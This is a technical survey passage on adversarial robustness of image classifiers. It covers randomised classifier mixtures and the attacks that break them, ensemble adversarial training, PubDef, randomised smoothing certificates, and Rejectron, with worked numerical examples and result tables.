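Much of the loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from poor generalisation. The adversarially trained network labelled about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed the gap. Adding dropout to TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. This supports the view that at least part of the trade-off comes from the training methods.

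Robust training can also make a network worse at handling changes that no attacker chose. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced accuracy from about 85% to 55% on images with the most severe change in contrast.

### The experiment with random features

Shi's thesis offers another explanation, attributing the trade-off to the training algorithm and too little data. The experiment uses 2,000 examples with 500 weak features. Each feature has standard deviation 1 and a mean of +0.05 or −0.05, depending on the label. Shi then adds up to 24,000 pure-noise features with standard deviation 0.1 and trains linear classifiers.

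Adding noise features kept raising test accuracy even after the classifiers labelled every training example correctly, while accuracy under attack fell. Without noise features, many weak features got weights with the wrong sign because the classifier had to adjust those weights to fit individual training examples. With enough noise features, the classifier could use them to fit the examples instead, and the weights on the weak features moved towards their correct signs.

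Shi explains the effect for support vector machines, whose weights depend only on the support vectors, which are the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Adding noise features turns more examples into support vectors, so the classifier estimates the weak features from more data. Shi proves that with enough noise features, each remaining example has at least about a one in five chance of becoming a support vector.

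A simplified calculation, which is not in the thesis, shows why the classifier also becomes easier to attack. Suppose every example counts equally, so that each feature's weight is its average product with the label. The weak features then give a typical score of 1.25 in favour of the right class, and the absolute values of their weights add up to about 25. Each noise feature has a weight of about 0.002 in absolute value, but 24,000 of them add up to about 43. On a clean test example, the noise features' contributions mostly cancel and change the score by about 0.03, but an attacker can shift every feature so that the effects add up. The noise features therefore reduce the change per feature needed to erase the typical score from 0.05 to 0.018.

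Shi concludes that the features behind adversarial examples need not be meaningful, contrary to Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment shows that this is possible in a linear model, but it does not explain why networks trained on perturbed images with wrong labels can classify real ones. As a possible defence, Shi suggests placing each training image inside a larger unrelated image and removing the surroundings at test time, so that the network can fit noise in a part of the input that attackers cannot reach.

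### Which results apply to a transfer attacker

The formula for noise, the sphere theorem and the general concentration theorem give reasons to expect a high robust error. They concern whether a harmful perturbation exists, but an attacker who cannot see the classifier also has to find one. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary at distance 0.23 from a CIFAR-10 image, and secret randomness makes every direction of the boundary equally likely. An attacker who knows the direction needs a perturbation just over 0.23 long, while one who doesn't know it succeeds only 1% of the time with a perturbation of length 5.5, no better than random noise of that length. Real classifiers trained on the same data share many fragile directions, so a secret code gives far less protection than in this example.

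The concentration theorem also applies to ensembles that abstain, because it holds for any kind of unwanted output. If an ensemble returns wrong labels less often, the theorem allows the inputs it mislabels to be further from typical inputs, but on the sphere that distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls.

Adversarial error cannot exceed robust error, so an upper bound on robust error also bounds the adversarial error that any attacker can cause. Lange and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers transfer attacks, provided the data are Gaussian. The results of Pal and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues would also cover these attacks for a defender who had the robust classifier, but they prove only that one exists. The bounds for the secret-code ensemble apply only to attackers who must choose a perturbation without knowing the code, and they allow the robust error to be as high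 as 100%.

Shi's linear model suggests that a secret code could hide one kind of fragility well. If there are N equally common classes and a coin toss gives each one a sign, the weight of a noise feature depends on all N signs. An attacker who trains many random classifiers learns only the part of that weight that comes from the image's class and the target class. With ten classes, the resulting perturbation has about 45% of the effect on the noise features that it would have if the attacker knew the code, and with 100 classes it has about 14%. Transfer in real networks cannot all come from noise of this kind, because perturbations also transfer between networks trained on different images.

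## Choosing a classifier at random for each query

With the secret-code ensemble, the defender makes the random choices once, before the first query. A defender can instead make a new random choice for every query. The simplest way is to train a pool of classifiers, f₁ to f_M, and answer each query with one of them, choosing fᵢ with probability αᵢ. Such a mixture takes no more computing time per query than a single classifier, because the server runs only one of them.

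In 2018, before most of the theory about random selection was developed, Yan Zhou and colleagues proposed choosing at random from a pool of neural networks. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) added random choices to both the training and use of a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and tested the result on spam filtering and intrusion detection.

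### The expected error of a mixture

For an image x with correct label y, the attacker's best chance of success against a mixture is

max over ρ in P of Σᵢ αᵢ · [ fᵢ(x + ρ) ≠ y ]

where the bracket is 1 if fᵢ mislabels the perturbed image and 0 otherwise. The average of this over test images is the mixture's expected error under attack. If the pool contains only one classifier, it is the same as the robust error.

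Suppose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, both label an image correctly, but the perturbation ρ fools only f₁ and the opposite perturbation, −ρ, fools only f₂. An attacker who knows which classifier will answer always succeeds. Choosing between the classifiers with equal probability halves the attacker's success rate, because either perturbation works only half the time. If f₁ is chosen with probability 0.7 and f₂ with probability 0.3, the attacker would use ρ and succeed 70% of the time. Mixing doesn't help if some perturbation fools both classifiers, because that perturbation succeeds whichever one answers.

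Many pairs fall between these cases. If two linear classifiers have boundaries equally far from the image, in directions at right angles, fooling both takes a perturbation about 1.41 times as long as fooling one. Mixing them helps only if the radius is smaller than that length.

The maximum in the formula is the best chance of success for an attacker who knows every classifier and every probability, but not which classifier the server will draw. An attacker with a substitute model knows less. It must also choose some ρ before the draw, so its chance of success is the sum for that ρ, which cannot exceed the maximum. Answers to earlier queries may reveal something about the classifiers, but the maximum already allows for full knowledge of them, and no answer can reveal a draw that hasn't happened yet. The bound therefore covers attackers who send adaptive queries, which Theorem 4 does not,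 but it covers only one attempt.

### When randomness helps

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model attack and defence in two-class classification as a game. The attacker incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each image it changes; in a second version, the penalty depends on the size of the change. The paper proves that no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack are best responses to each other. Therefore, an attack designed to work against an unknown classifier always does worse than one tailored to the classifier it is used against.

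For any deterministic classifier h₁, some mixture also provably does better. To build it, the defender works out the best attack on h₁, finds the classifier h₂ that does best against that attack, and mixes h₁ with h₂. The proof requires the probability α of choosing h₁ to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ.

The mixture's advantage over h₁ depends heavily on λ, the penalty for perturbing an image. Suppose λ = 0.3 and the mixture uses h₁ with probability α = 0.8. If the attacker can push an image across h₁'s boundary, doing so yields 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 against h₁ alone but only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 against the mixture, provided h₂ still classifies the image correctly. Adding h₂ also creates new weak spots, where a perturbation fools h₂ but not h₁. Attacking one of these would yield 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the attacker leaves it alone. Without the penalty, the attacker would exploit these weak spots too.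 As λ approaches zero, α has to approach 1, and the mixture becomes h₁ again.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, drop the cost and let the attacker randomise as well. They allow any number of classes and almost any family of classifiers. The loss must have an upper limit and meet a continuity condition, which the ordinary count of errors does for networks with continuous outputs, at least with two classes, if a tie counts as an error. Under these assumptions, the following two quantities are equal:

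- the lowest expected error that a defender can guarantee by choosing a mixture, when the attacker knows the mixture
- the highest expected error that an attacker can guarantee by choosing a random attack, when the defender knows the attack and picks the best classifier against it

An attacker who has never seen the classifier can therefore do as well against the best possible mixture as one who knows the whole mixture. But they must first solve the whole game, which nobody can do for real photographs. This doesn't contradict the result of Pinot and colleagues, which assumes that the defender can't randomise and that the attacker is penalised for each change.

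Meunier and colleagues use inputs on a line to illustrate the benefit of mixing classifiers. Half of the inputs are at 0 and have the label −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, all with the label +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. Classifier f₁ returns +1 only to the left of −0.5, and f₂ only to the right of 0.5. Each classifier alone has a robust error of 100%. An even mixture has an expected error of 75%, because the attacker must move an input at 0 either left or right and can fool only one of the two classifiers.

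This mixture beats f₁ and f₂, but a deterministic classifier that always returns −1 does better than the mixture. It is wrong on half of the inputs, and no attack can increase its error.

In 2023 Lucas Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two classes, for every randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier returns +1 on input x. Each cut-off between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that returns +1 wherever p(x) is above the cut-off. For an input of class +1, the attacker finds the lowest value of p within reach, p_min, and fools the randomised classifier with probability 1 − p_min. The same change to the input fools every deterministic classifier whose cut-off is at least p_min, which is a share 1 − p_min of them. The same reasoning works for class −1. The average error of the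 deterministic classifiers under attack therefore equals that of the randomised classifier, and at least one of them does no worse than the average.

In the example on the line, cut-offs below 0.5 give a robust error of 100%, and those above it give the classifier that always returns −1, with an error of 50%. The average is 75%. But computing p(x) means running every classifier in the pool, so the defender no longer saves computing time. The result also doesn't cover a defender who can only use the classifiers already in the pool, one at a time. For defences that add random noise to the input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness while keeping the performance.

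With three or more classes, randomness can be necessary to minimise robust error, as Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues found in 2025. For example, suppose that one image from each of three classes lies at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.9, and that the attacker can move an image by up to 1. The attacker can then move either image in any pair to the midpoint between them. A deterministic classifier gives that point only one label, so the attacker can fool it on at least one image of every pair. At most one of the three images is therefore safe, and the robust error is at least 67%. However, no single point is within the attacker's reach from all three images, because even the centre of the triangle is 1.1 from each corner. At any point the attacker can reach from two images, a randomised classifier can choose between their labels with equal probability, which reduces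 the expected error to 50%.

### How a gradient attack missed half the answer

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first adversarially, then trained the second in the ordinary way on images perturbed to fool the first. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time. Under projected gradient descent at a radius of 0.031, it labelled 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

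The attack, which used expectation over transformation, was weaker than it looked. It followed the gradient of the loss averaged over both networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that, for linear classifiers, following this gradient amounts to attacking an averaged classifier that may not be in the mixture.

Suppose an image is 0.9 from the boundary of f₁ and 0.9 from the boundary of f₂, in directions at right angles, and the attacker may move it by 1. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it, so the attacker can succeed half the time. But with the usual logistic loss, the average loss is highest halfway between the two directions. An attack that maximises the average loss therefore moves the image only 0.71 closer to each boundary, so it crosses neither and never succeeds.

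The replacement attack, ARC, considers the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it finds the shortest path across the decision boundary, adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation, and keeps the result only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers that all label the image correctly, ARC always finds a harmful perturbation if one exists, though not necessarily the most harmful one. For neural networks, it treats each network as linear over a short distance and repeats the procedure.

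The table shows the accuracy under attack of mixtures trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. The attack radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, averaged gradient | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
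| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every row, the mixture appeared much more robust than the single network but was actually less robust. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and attacked with ARC, using only the first network was always best.

A simple calculation could have shown earlier that the 61.1% accuracy given for the ResNet-20 mixture was too high. The mixture's first network is the single network in the same row, and the mixture used it about 90% of the time. An attacker who ignores the second network fools the first on 54.3% of images, and so succeeds at least 0.9 × 54.3% ≈ 49% of the time. The mixture's accuracy under attack could therefore be no higher than about 51%. If the first network in Pinot and colleagues' own test was as vulnerable as their baseline, the same calculation gives a limit of about 54%, just below the 55% they reported.

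Restarting the old attack from ten random points made it slightly weaker. The measured accuracy rose because the restarts found perturbations that had a higher average loss but fooled fewer networks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that encourages networks to rely on different fragile features. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations computed against the others. An even mixture of the three was 43.4% accurate under the old attack and 14.9% accurate under ARC. If no perturbation had fooled more than one network, the mixture's accuracy would have been around 67%. The best perturbations therefore usually fooled two or three networks at once, even though perturbations aimed at a single network rarely transferred.

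### How much mixing can gain

In their next paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out what a mixture can achieve. For two classifiers with robust errors η₁ and η₂, let s be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but never both at once. An even mixture has an expected error of

(η₁ + η₂ − s) / 2

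This is lower than both η₁ and η₂ exactly when s is greater than the difference between them. Otherwise, no mixture beats the better classifier on its own. With errors of 50% and 54% and s = 20%, the even mixture's error is 42%. With s = 3%, it is 50.5%, so the defender does better using the first classifier alone.

An uneven mixture of two classifiers is never the only best choice. This is another reason to distrust the earlier experiments, in which a 90:10 split seemed best. For three classifiers, the defender needs to compare only ten sets of probabilities, such as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) or (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

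For any number of classifiers, sorted from the most robust to the least, the expected error is at least the smallest of

η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, η_M/M

and at most η_M, the error of the least robust member. If five classifiers each have a robust error of 58%, a mixture of them could in principle have an expected error as low as 11.6%. That would require the attacker never to fool more than one at a time, which is unlikely when perturbations transfer. If the second classifier's error is more than twice the first's, mixing those two cannot help.

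These limits guided a new training method, BARRE. It trains the first network adversarially. Each further network starts as a copy of the previous one and is trained on perturbations computed against the whole mixture, including the new network. Including the new network keeps it from becoming an easy target like the second network in Pinot and colleagues' method. The algorithm also occasionally adjusts the probabilities of choosing each network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC at a radius of 8/255, with four networks in the ResNet-18 mixtures and five in the others.

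| Defence | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 42.0% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Mixture of separately trained networks | 45.8% | 49.6% | 51.4% |
| Mixture trained with BARRE | 47.4% | 49.9% | 52.1% |

Mixing helps here by three to five percentage points, but most of the gain comes from mixing adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The expected error of the five separate ResNet-20s is 54%, far above the 11.6% that the bound would allow for five networks as vulnerable as the first. An ensemble that averages the outputs of four ResNet-18s, trained with another method, also reached about 52%, but it runs all four networks on every query.

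Meunier and colleagues had trained mixtures in a similar way and gained just over one percentage point on CIFAR-10. They tested the mixtures with a gradient attack adapted to them, so this gain is uncertain. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) instead limits the game to a list of known attacks and defences. The game then becomes a finite table, and linear programming quickly finds the best probabilities. These probabilities are best only against the listed attacks, and adding a missing attack such as ARC could change them.

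### The cost of fresh randomness

An attacker who fails against a mixture can send the same image again. If a perturbation works half the time, it succeeds at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. The table shows how quickly this probability rises with repeated tries, even when each try has a small chance of success.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
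|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

With enough attempts, the attacker fools the mixture on every image for which it can fool at least one member. The mixture is then no more robust than its least robust member, and usually less robust. The ResNet-20 mixture in BARRE contains the single network from the first row of BARRE's table, so a persistent attacker can reduce the mixture's accuracy from 47.4% to 42.0% or lower.

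Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking until they get what they want. It matters when an attacker can easily try many times and needs only one success, as when a spammer resends the same email. Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies and calculated how often the vote would go wrong at least once if someone kept resubmitting the image. When each attempt used fresh noise, accuracy fell with more attempts, even with 100 copies per vote. A version that reused the same noise every time had constant accuracy and was more robust in every comparison.

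They also tested whether the randomness had helped. They fixed the noise in three published defences and attacked the random and fixed versions of each with projected gradient descent, letting the attack use the fixed noise. The two versions of the voting defence were equally robust once it used about five copies. A second defence, which moves noisy images back towards realistic ones, behaved almost identically in both versions.

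The exception was the image-cleaning defence DiffPure. Its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern, so fresh noise made this attack less successful. Alternating between just two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning.

A server could try to prevent repeated attempts by calculating its "random" choice from the image and a secret key, so that identical images always get the same classifier. An attacker could get around this by changing one pixel by a single brightness step, which produces a new choice but hardly affects the perturbation.

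### Fresh choices and fixed secrets

Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who repeats the same input. Against that attacker, choosing one classifier in advance is never worse on average than drawing one for each query. This result does not cover an attacker who can vary the perturbation. In the first example of this section, ρ fools only f₁ and −ρ fools only f₂. The table shows the attacker's chance of at least one success in two attempts if the defender draws a classifier for each query, or draws one in advance and keeps it secret.

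| Attacker's two attempts | New draw each time | One secret draw |
|---|---|---|
| ρ twice | 75% | 50% |
| ρ, then −ρ | 75% | 100% |

Repeating one perturbation against a fixed secret doesn't improve an attacker's chances, but trying both options always succeeds. With M classifiers, each vulnerable to a different perturbation, an attacker who tries all M perturbations is certain to break a fixed secret. If the classifier is redrawn for each query, M attempts succeed at least once with probability about 63% for large M. A fixed secret therefore needs so many possible values that no short list of perturbations works against a large share of them.

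The secret-code ensemble can meet this condition. In the earlier example with 300 classifiers and a failure rate of 0.5, each perturbation chosen in advance succeeds with probability at most about 0.00001, so the probability that any of 800 such perturbations succeeds is at most about 1%. The remaining risk is that the attacker learns the secret from the answers and chooses better perturbations. A mixture that draws a new classifier for each query has no lasting secret to learn, but every query gives the attacker another chance.

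### Proving that no random attack works

ARC can show that a mixture is vulnerable, but it cannot prove that one is safe. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that can prove safety for very small cases. The attacker knows the classifiers and commits to a random choice among several attacks, each of which assigns a perturbation to every image. The defender then uses the classifier with the lowest expected error. The pool is robust at level α if this error is below α for every random attack within the radius.

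The attacker moves first here, but by the minimax theorem for finite games, the order does not matter if both sides may randomise. A proof of robustness at level α therefore also shows that some mixture of the classifiers has an expected error below α on those images, even if the attacker knows the mixture. The proof does not guarantee this for other mixtures, such as choosing each classifier with equal probability.

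Gross and colleagues prove that deciding whether a successful random attack exists is NP-hard, so the search probably takes exponential time in the worst case. They also show that the attacker never needs to mix more than (|X| + 1)^M attacks for |X| images and M classifiers, because only the number of images each classifier mislabels matters. For four images and three classifiers, the limit is 125 attacks. A standard result about finite games shows that the attacker never needs more attacks than there are classifiers for an optimal mix, so three are enough in this example.

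The search translates the networks, perturbations and probabilities into constraints and passes them to a solver. The experiments used pools of two or three small networks that each distinguish two handwritten digits or two traffic signs, with at most four images, shrunk to between 6 × 6 and 10 × 10 pixels. One type of solver never finished within two hours when the pool was robust. The other, which handles linear constraints with some whole-number variables, usually took a few minutes or less.

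The solver's attacks were much stronger than attacks built against one classifier at a time. At large radii, choosing with equal probability among the best attacks on each of three classifiers gave an expected error of 33%, while the solver found attacks that fooled all three on every image. ARC exposed the same weakness in the DVERGE mixture.

The proofs of robustness cover only tiny perturbations. In the main tests, the pixel changes added up to at most 0.1 over the whole image. For traffic signs, the solver ran out of time at 0.1 and succeeded only at 0.01. All but one of these proofs used α = 1, which rules out only an attack that fools every classifier on every image.

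## Guarantees against wider classes of attackers

The secret-code ensemble guards against attackers who don't know the code, and a mixture guards against attackers who don't know which classifier will be used. Other guarantees define attackers by the substitute models they can get, by how far they may change an image, or by their computing power. Guarantees that cover more attackers are usually weaker or need stronger assumptions about the data.

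### Training on other networks' perturbations

A defender who expects transfer attacks can train on them. Ordinary adversarial training computes its perturbations on the network being trained, which can lead to gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains that this happens with single-step perturbations because the network can lower its training loss by making the loss surface sharply curved around each image instead of becoming robust.

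An Inception v3 network trained this way on ImageNet mislabelled 26.6% of images perturbed using its own gradients, but 36.3% of images perturbed using the gradients of an undefended Inception v4. When the attacker took a small random step before computing the network's own gradient, the error rose to 64.8%.

Ensemble adversarial training produces a single network, trained partly on perturbations computed from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken these perturbations by distorting its own gradient. For each batch, the algorithm randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed networks, and replaces half of the images with versions perturbed to fool that network.

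| Network | Source of training perturbations | Error on clean images | Highest error under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two others | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three others | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8% | 34.5% |
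| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two others | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The last column covers 20 transfer attacks at a radius of 16/256, generated from three networks that were not used in training, both separately and together. All three were undefended convolutional networks much like those used in training, so this was a fairly easy test against new attackers.

### How different may a new attacker be?

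Tramèr and colleagues also give a guarantee for attackers the network has not met, taken from the theory of domain adaptation. This theory concerns classifiers that learn from some sources of data and then face another source. Here each training attacker A₁ to A_k is a source of perturbed images, and a new attacker A* is the source the classifier faces later. If the network resists the training attackers, its error against A* is bounded, provided that A* is not much stronger than they are on average. Bounds of this type have the form

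error against A* ≤ average error against A₁, …, A_k + D + sampling error

D is the largest gap, among all classifiers that the training could have produced, between a classifier's error against A* and its average error against the training attackers. If the network mislabels 10% of the training attackers' images and D is 5%, the network's error against A* is at most 15% plus the sampling error.

D can be close to 100%, because large networks are flexible enough that one of them may resist every training attacker and still fail against A*. Nobody can measure D for an attacker who has not appeared yet. The guarantee does not cover attackers who obtain the trained network itself. With repeated steps, they fool it about as often as they fool a network trained only on its own perturbations.

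A classifier can also satisfy a bound on average error and still do very badly against some attacks. In a 2017 defence contest at NIPS, the Inception ResNet v2 from the last row of the table came first of 70 entries in the opening round. It labelled 95.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 97.9% of clean ones. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks brought it down to 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, applied random changes to images before passing them to the released network.

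The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the training images. It does not stop an attacker from training a substitute in the same way as the target. In one test of such an attack, perturbations from the Inception v3 trained with three helper models did not fool the one trained with two. Stronger transfer methods have appeared since, and Zhao and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain by training the substitute like the target.

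### A game against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) lists the possible attacks. The attacker can download any public model for the task and run any known transfer attack on it, but cannot train or fine-tune a network or make many queries. With *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms, the attacker has *s·a* options, so the contest is a finite game.

In a first, small version of the game, with four public models and one attack algorithm, the defender trains four networks, each on the perturbations from one public model, and picks among them at random. If both sides play optimally, the defender labels 73.0% of attacked images correctly.

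The defender can do better by training a single network on all the attacks, minimising

E[ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

where xᵢ is the image after attack i and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. With equal weights, this network labelled between 90.4% and 96.3% of images correctly under each of the four attacks. A single network can learn to resist all of them, so the defender does not have to gamble on which one will come. No efficient method is known for finding the best weights.

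For the full defence, Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's total length, and training to withstand corruptions such as noise. They trained the defence on one model per group, leaving out the third group for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because few such models were public. They then tested it against 264 attacks, made by running 11 algorithms on each of 24 public models. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under the most successful of these attacks. TRS is the ensemble by Yang and colleagues.

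| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | – | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

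PubDef was the most accurate defence in every column, and on CIFAR-10 it lost almost no clean accuracy. It was trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Including the attacks left out of training lowered its worst accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that perturbations from public models vary in only a few basic ways.

The groups still differ a good deal. Leaving out either the corruption-trained model or the one trained with a limit on total length lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by roughly 30 points, so D can be large even among public models.

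Each accuracy under attack in the table was measured by using the same attack on every image. An attacker who sends several of the 264 versions of an image needs only one to work, so accuracy against that attacker could be lower than the table shows.

PubDef also depends on keeping the network secret and limiting queries. An attacker who has the network's parameters can reduce its accuracy to 0%. An attack that sends 1,000 queries and reads the confidence scores reduces its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%. Adding random noise to each query raises accuracy under this attack to 79.8% but lowers clean accuracy to 88.9%.

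These results are empirical and don't prove security, and they don't cover the attacker that Shi and colleagues consider. Anyone with suitable data could train their own PubDef network and attack it with full access to its gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who trains a private substitute might get past the defence.

### Every change within a radius

Randomised smoothing protects against every sufficiently small change to an image, even if the attacker has the network's parameters. The server makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all with the same network and returns the most common label. The secret ensemble instead collects one vote from each of many classifiers.

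Let p be the probability that the network returns the winning label on a noisy copy, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee that Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, restates. If p is above 1/2, no perturbation of total length up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the winner. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.64.

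The formula is the same as Ford and colleagues' distance to a flat boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case here because, if a network has 90% of the votes at one point, its share falls fastest as the image moves when the boundary is flat. If the starting share is p, then after the image moves a distance u the share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − u/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 leaves at least half.

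If the server also knows that no other label has a probability above p₂, it can use a more generous formula:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1, this gives 0.38, while the simpler formula gives only 0.13.

The server has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate and abstains if that estimate is not above 1/2. Even if 200 copies all get the same label, the server can conclude only that p ≥ 0.966 at 99.9% confidence, which limits R to 0.91 for σ = 0.5. With 1,950 copies, the limit is 1.35.

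The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of images, but the certificate is useful only if the network classifies noisy inputs correctly. Li tested this with language models that classify network traffic, adding noise only to the features that an attacker controls directly. On two datasets, models fine-tuned on clean data had certified accuracies between 14% and 57%, compared with between 68% and 100% for models fine-tuned with noise.

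### How small the certified changes are

On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 lets an attacker change every brightness value by just under 3 of the 255 steps. The usual attack radius of 8 steps per value allows perturbations of length up to 1.74.

The difference is much larger on ImageNet. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 copies per image. At the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, this radius covers a change of one brightness step in fewer than 1% of the values. A transfer attack that moves every value by 16 steps, as in many of the earlier comparisons, makes a change about 170 times as long as this radius.

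Smoothing certified 70.06% of the ImageNet images, and 56.08% of all images were both certified and correctly classified, so about a fifth of the certificates were for wrong labels. For comparison, a method that verifies a specially designed network in one pass had a certified accuracy of 35.0%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They replace most of the sampling with a quick test tuned on unlabelled images, which cuts the number of passes through the network from 2,000 to 51 per image. A changed label passes the test at most 5% of the time on average over future inputs, but the method no longer guarantees anything about a particular image.

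A substitute model does not help an attacker who must stay within the certified radius, unless the server overestimated p, which is unlikely. Beyond the radius, transfer attacks may work as before. The attacker can also make the server abstain by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied.

### Does a certificate mean security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people read too much into these certificates. A certificate shows that the label stays the same nearby, but not that it is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. Suppose a photograph is 0.5 from the boundary and an attacker moves it 0.8 straight across. The server receives an image 0.3 inside the wrong region and can certify the wrong label up to a radius of 0.3. The paper also describes a classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 on every input. With σ = 0.5, all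 its answers would have a certified radius of 0.34, and nearly all of them could be wrong.

They add that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees the certified radius knows that no perturbation within it changes the label, and can skip searching there. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that operators who believe in a "guarantee" will drop other protections, even though the usual certificates do not cover changes such as rotating the image.

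These objections concern how people use the certificates, and the mathematics is correct. If an attacker can move images by no more than r, and the received image has a certificate for r, then it gets the same label as the original image would have. Cullen and colleagues accept this. But the server cannot tell from the image whether the attacker moved it by more than r.

### Arbitrary inputs

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser removed the limit on the attacker's changes, allowing any test input, including ones unlike any in the training data. In return, the learner may abstain, and it receives the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it classifies any of them.

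They assume that the correct labels follow some rule h from a known class of rules. The class has a VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, d is 3. The learner has N labelled examples from the natural distribution and a test batch of N inputs. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, state the guarantee in terms of

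b = √( (2d/N) · log(2N) + (1/N) · log(1/κ) )

With probability at least 1 − κ, whatever batch the attacker sends:

- the learner mislabels at most a share b of the batch
- the resulting classifier abstains on at most a share b of new natural inputs

For d = 10, N = 100,000 and κ = 1%, b is 5% or 6%, depending on the base of the logarithm.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first finds a rule f that fits all the labelled examples. It then looks for another rule that agrees with f on those examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until no such rule is left. The true rule h agrees with f on the examples, so if f were wrong about many of the remaining test inputs, h would be another such rule and the search would not have ended.

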